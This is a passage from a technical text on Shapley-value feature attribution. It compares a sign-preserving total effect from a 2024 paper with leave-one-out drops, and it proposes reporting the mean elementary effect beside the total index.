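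*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) describes a total effect that keeps its sign. This is the sum of a feature's separate effect, measured from the reference point, and all the interactions that involve the feature. For feature 2 of the three-feature model, it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. But in a masked model this total always equals the leave-one-out drop, so it depends on a single starting point, as Fel and colleagues' sign does.

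A better solution is to report the mean elementary effect beside the total index. Each flip used for the total index gives a signed change in the output before the tester squares it, and the mean elementary effect is the average of these signed changes. It restores the sign without any extra runs. If the mean is near zero and the total index is large, as in the exclusive-or model, the feature raises the output in some settings and lowers it in others. No single sign would be right in that case, so the tester can report the share of masks in which restoring the feature raises the output.
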